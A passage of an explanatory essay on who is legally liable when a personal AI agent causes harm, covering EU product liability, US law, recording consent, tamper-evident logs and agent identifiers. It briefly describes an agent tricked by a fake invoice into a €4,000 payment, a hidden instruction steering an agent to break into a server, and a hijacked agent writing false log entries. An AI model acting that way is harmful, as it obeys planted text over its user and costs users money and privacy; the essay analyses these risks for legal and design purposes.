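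The new directive expressly covers software, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. But it compensates only certain kinds of damage, and this matters more in Ruth's case than any question about AI:

| What the agent does | Does the directive cover the damage? |
|---|---|
| Pays €4,000 to a fraudster | probably not, because the loss is purely financial |
| Reveals Daniel's remark | no, unless it causes medically recognised psychological harm |
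| Deletes the only copies of Ruth's family photos | yes |
| Turns on the oven and starts a kitchen fire | yes |
| Gives wrong advice about tablets | uncertain, because information alone isn't a product |

Neither Ruth nor Daniel could therefore rely on the directive for what happened. Ruth might have a claim against the app maker under her contract or under national negligence law, where she would usually have to prove fault. Some countries, such as France, compensate purely financial losses more readily than others, such as Germany. Her bank might have to refund the payment if she didn't authorise it, but a court may decide that she authorised it by letting the agent pay bills. Daniel might have a claim under data protection law. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made fault easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

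If the agent had started a kitchen fire instead, Ruth would have a much stronger claim. The app maker would be liable for a defect in the finished app even if the defect came from the free model inside it. It couldn't avoid this liability with a warning or a clause in its terms, and it couldn't reduce its share by blaming a hacker who exploited the defect. It would also remain responsible for failing to provide security updates as long as it could supply them. A court could reduce the compensation if Ruth's own carelessness had contributed, for example by ignoring an update.

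Under the directive, a product may also be defective if it fails to stay safe when it loses its internet connection. The maker of a tiered app could therefore be liable for the resulting harm if its router gave dangerous tasks to the phone's model whenever the signal was poor.

The hobbyist would probably owe nothing, because the directive excludes open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that sold the modified model could be liable, because anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer. The company could escape liability by proving that the defect was in a part it hadn't changed, but this is difficult when retraining has altered weights throughout the model.

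Where product safety rules set no other test, a change in a product's performance or purpose can count as a substantial modification only if the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee it. A developer that tests what happens when people remove a model's refusals, as OpenAI did, has foreseen that change. A company that sold an uncensored version could therefore argue that it hadn't substantially modified the product. No court has had the chance to rule on that argument, but accepting it would penalize the developer for testing carefully.

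Whether Ruth could claim from the original developer depends on two unsettled questions. The directive doesn't mention model weights, which do nothing until a program runs them, so a court would have to decide whether they count as software. It would also have to decide whether a company that gives weights away is acting commercially. Supplying something for free can still be commercial, for example if the supplier collects personal data in exchange and uses it for purposes such as advertising. A university that publishes a model for research is more clearly outside the directive.

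The cloud provider would be liable if its own model were defective, but in this case the model's instruction was correct. The phone maker isn't responsible merely because its phone can run the app, but it could be if it presented the agent as part of the phone.

Exemptions for open-source software differ between EU laws, so the same developer can be exempt under one and covered by another, as inno3's *Open source and AI* points out. A company that publishes open weights as part of its business could be exempt from most AI Act paperwork and still face a product liability claim.

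### What American law leaves to general rules

State laws on frontier AI don't cover the models in these agents. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows California's law and takes effect on January 1, 2027. On the assumptions above, training a 30-billion-parameter model takes about a fifteenth of the threshold compute, and training Ruth's 4-billion-parameter model takes less than a hundredth. A large company that also trains frontier models has duties for those, but its small models stay below the threshold.

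These laws also concern a different kind of harm. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The worm experiment suggests that small models could contribute to harm on that scale, but a law based on training compute wouldn't cover them.

If Ruth lived in the United States, she would have to rely mostly on general law, which varies by state. Courts traditionally applied strict product liability to physical goods and still disagree about whether it covers software. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that product liability claims over the design of a chatbot app could go ahead. Even if Ruth's court agreed, many states don't allow tort claims for purely financial losses, so she might again be unable to recover her lost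 payment. The app's terms might also limit what she could recover under her contract.

Negligence law allows a claim against someone who failed to take reasonable care and caused foreseeable harm. The app maker is again the most natural defendant, because it could have foreseen that an agent with access to payments would receive fake invoices. A claim against the original developer is weaker, since others changed the model and decided what it could do. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that someone else's actions caused the loss.

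Daniel would have trouble winning a lawsuit if the agent quoted him accurately. Defamation requires a false statement, and privacy claims over private facts usually require disclosure to the public, not to one manager. He would have a stronger claim if the agent had misheard him and reported something he never said.

Computer-misuse law mainly covers deliberate acts. Someone who tells an agent to break into a server is responsible for the break-in, whether or not the model runs locally. If a hidden instruction makes a user's agent do the same, the user lacks the intent required by the main US federal law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The law is less clear when a user permits an agent to enter a website but the website's owner forbids it. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over this in November 2025, after Perplexity's agent shopped on Amazon through customers' accounts.

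### Consent to recording

The note about Daniel raises a separate legal problem because he never agreed to let Ruth's earbuds process what he said. Under US federal law, one person in a conversation may generally record it without telling the others. About a dozen states, including California, require everyone's consent in at least some situations. California's rule covers confidential conversations and lets a victim claim $5,000 per violation without proving any loss. A remark in a closed meeting room would probably be confidential, but one in a busy open-plan office might not be.

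An always-on agent can record conversations its owner isn't part of, which wouldn't happen with an ordinary voice recorder switched on only for the owner's own conversations. If Ruth's earbuds pick up two strangers talking quietly at the next table, her consent doesn't count even under the federal rule, because she isn't part of their conversation. Deleting the sound may not help, because the federal law prohibits intentionally using a device to acquire the contents of a private conversation, and a transcript contains them. Ruth could argue that she didn't intend to capture the strangers' conversation, but that argument is weaker if she knows the agent transcribes everyone nearby.

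Local processing can reduce the legal risk for companies. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a federal court in California allowed a wiretapping case to proceed partly because Google allegedly could use other businesses' customer calls to improve its own AI. A company that never receives the speech can't use it that way, but Ruth still has the same duty to get consent.

European law is often stricter. In Germany, recording someone's private speech without permission is a crime. EU data protection law exempts purely personal activities, but the Court of Justice ruled in *Ryneš* (2014) that this exemption didn't cover a home security camera that also filmed the street. Earbuds that record colleagues at work might fall outside the exemption for a similar reason.

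A maker could reduce these problems by having the agent keep only Ruth's words until others agree. The agent would then miss Daniel's suggestion to move the meeting unless Ruth repeated it aloud.

### Who holds the evidence

To win a case, Ruth has to show what went wrong, but the records of the payment are in several places. Her email provider has the fake invoice, and her bank has a record of the payment. The phone may have a log of the tool call and the router's decision. The cloud provider may have the instruction to compare account numbers, unless it deletes requests immediately. Without that record, Ruth can't easily show whether the cloud model gave bad advice or the phone's model ignored good advice.

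A sealed server that keeps no records protects Ruth's medical history but also discards evidence that might help her. Her phone can solve this by saving a copy of each request and answer. If the cloud provider signed each answer with a cryptographic key, Ruth could later prove that she hadn't altered it, and the provider wouldn't need to store it.

The app maker has good reason to doubt an unsigned log on Ruth's phone, because she could have edited it. A common protection gives each entry a fingerprint that also depends on the previous entry's fingerprint:

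fingerprintₙ = hash(entryₙ, fingerprintₙ₋₁)

The hash is the same kind of fingerprint that attestation uses, and changing even one letter of an entry changes it. If Ruth edited the fifth entry, its fingerprint and all the later ones would no longer match, but she could recalculate them all. To prevent this, the phone needs to send the latest fingerprint to an outside service, perhaps once an hour. A typical fingerprint is 32 bytes and, if the software mixes in a random value, reveals nothing useful about the entries. The stored fingerprint proves that the log hasn't changed since the phone sent it, but not that the log was complete or true when the agent wrote it, because a hijacked agent could have recorded a false entry.

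If Ruth keeps the open-weight model's exact file, settings and input, an expert can rerun the decision and test whether the model regularly ignores such conditions. Random choices during generation can change the result, so the expert would need to repeat the test many times. Such testing is often not possible with a hosted model, because the provider may have replaced or withdrawn it by the time the case reaches court.

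Where the Product Liability Directive applies, it helps with this problem of proof. It requires courts to order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once a claim is plausible, and to presume the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, Ruth only has to show that a defect was likely. A missing log also counts against the manufacturer, but only if the law required the product to keep one, and the AI Act's logging rules for high-risk systems don't cover bill-paying assistants.

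The app maker can also request evidence from Ruth if it needs it for its defence. Her agent's log may contain details of her illness and months of Daniel's conversations. A court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and consider other people's interests. The app maker could make disclosure easier to limit by storing a record of each payment separately from the agent's general memory.

### Identifiers for agents

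Some researchers propose giving agents identifiers so that people and companies know what they are dealing with. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) discusses identifiers alongside monitoring and activity logs. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes extending existing login systems so that an agent can prove which user authorised it and what it may do.

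With this approach, the limited bank login suggested earlier could become a credential that allows payments of up to €200 to people Ruth has paid before. The agent would sign each payment with it, and the bank would reject the €4,000 payment automatically. If the agent made a wrong payment within its limits, the signature would show that the agent made it and not Ruth. It could also show which version of the app was running, but not why the model made the decision.

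An identifier helps against misuse only if banks, shops and message services refuse to deal with agents that lack one, because scammers can otherwise go without. Even then, scammers could pretend to be ordinary human users or steal someone else's credential. An identifier is still useful to people like Ruth, who want their agents to have limited powers, even if not everyone adopts it.

How much privacy Ruth loses depends on the design. If her agent used the same identifier everywhere, her pharmacy, her bank and a restaurant could combine their records and learn as much as a cloud provider that sees all her requests. If it used a different identifier for each service, only the issuer would know that they all belonged to her, and a court could order the issuer to identify her if the agent caused harm. However, this would make the issuer a target for hackers and governments. Requiring an approved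 model for the credential would also be a mistake, because it would exclude people who modify their own.

### Whether developers should have more duties

The main argument for giving the original developer more duties is that it can do things nobody later in the chain can do as well. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, test what a model can do without its refusals, and delay a release that looks too risky. A hobbyist or small app maker usually lacks the money and information to do this. If developers never have to pay for any of the harm, they have less reason to spend money on preventing it. The current EU rules for small open models require a copyright policy but no safety tests.

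The case against making developers liable is that they can't predict or supervise what strangers build. If the developer of Ruth's model had to pay whenever someone carelessly connected it to a bank account, the developer would be paying for the app maker's decisions. Meta could afford to insure against such claims, but a university group probably couldn't, and it might stop publishing its models. That would set back safety research that depends on public weights. Rules written for developers could also leave the market to the few companies that can afford lawyers.

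These arguments are partly about different duties. A duty to compensate victims for every misuse would fall mostly on people who publish research. A duty to test a model before release and publish the results would cost far less, and regulators could limit it to models that score well on tests of dangerous skills. Training compute is a poor way to choose those models, because small models keep getting more capable for the same compute. Academic groups could share the cost of testing, or a public institute could test their models for them.

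Responsibility for harm like Ruth's should usually fall on whoever gave the model access to her money and profited from it. EU product law already takes this approach for fires and deleted photos. Extending it to payments that an agent makes by mistake would help Ruth more than any new duty on the developer, and the hobbyist would still be free to publish the next version.
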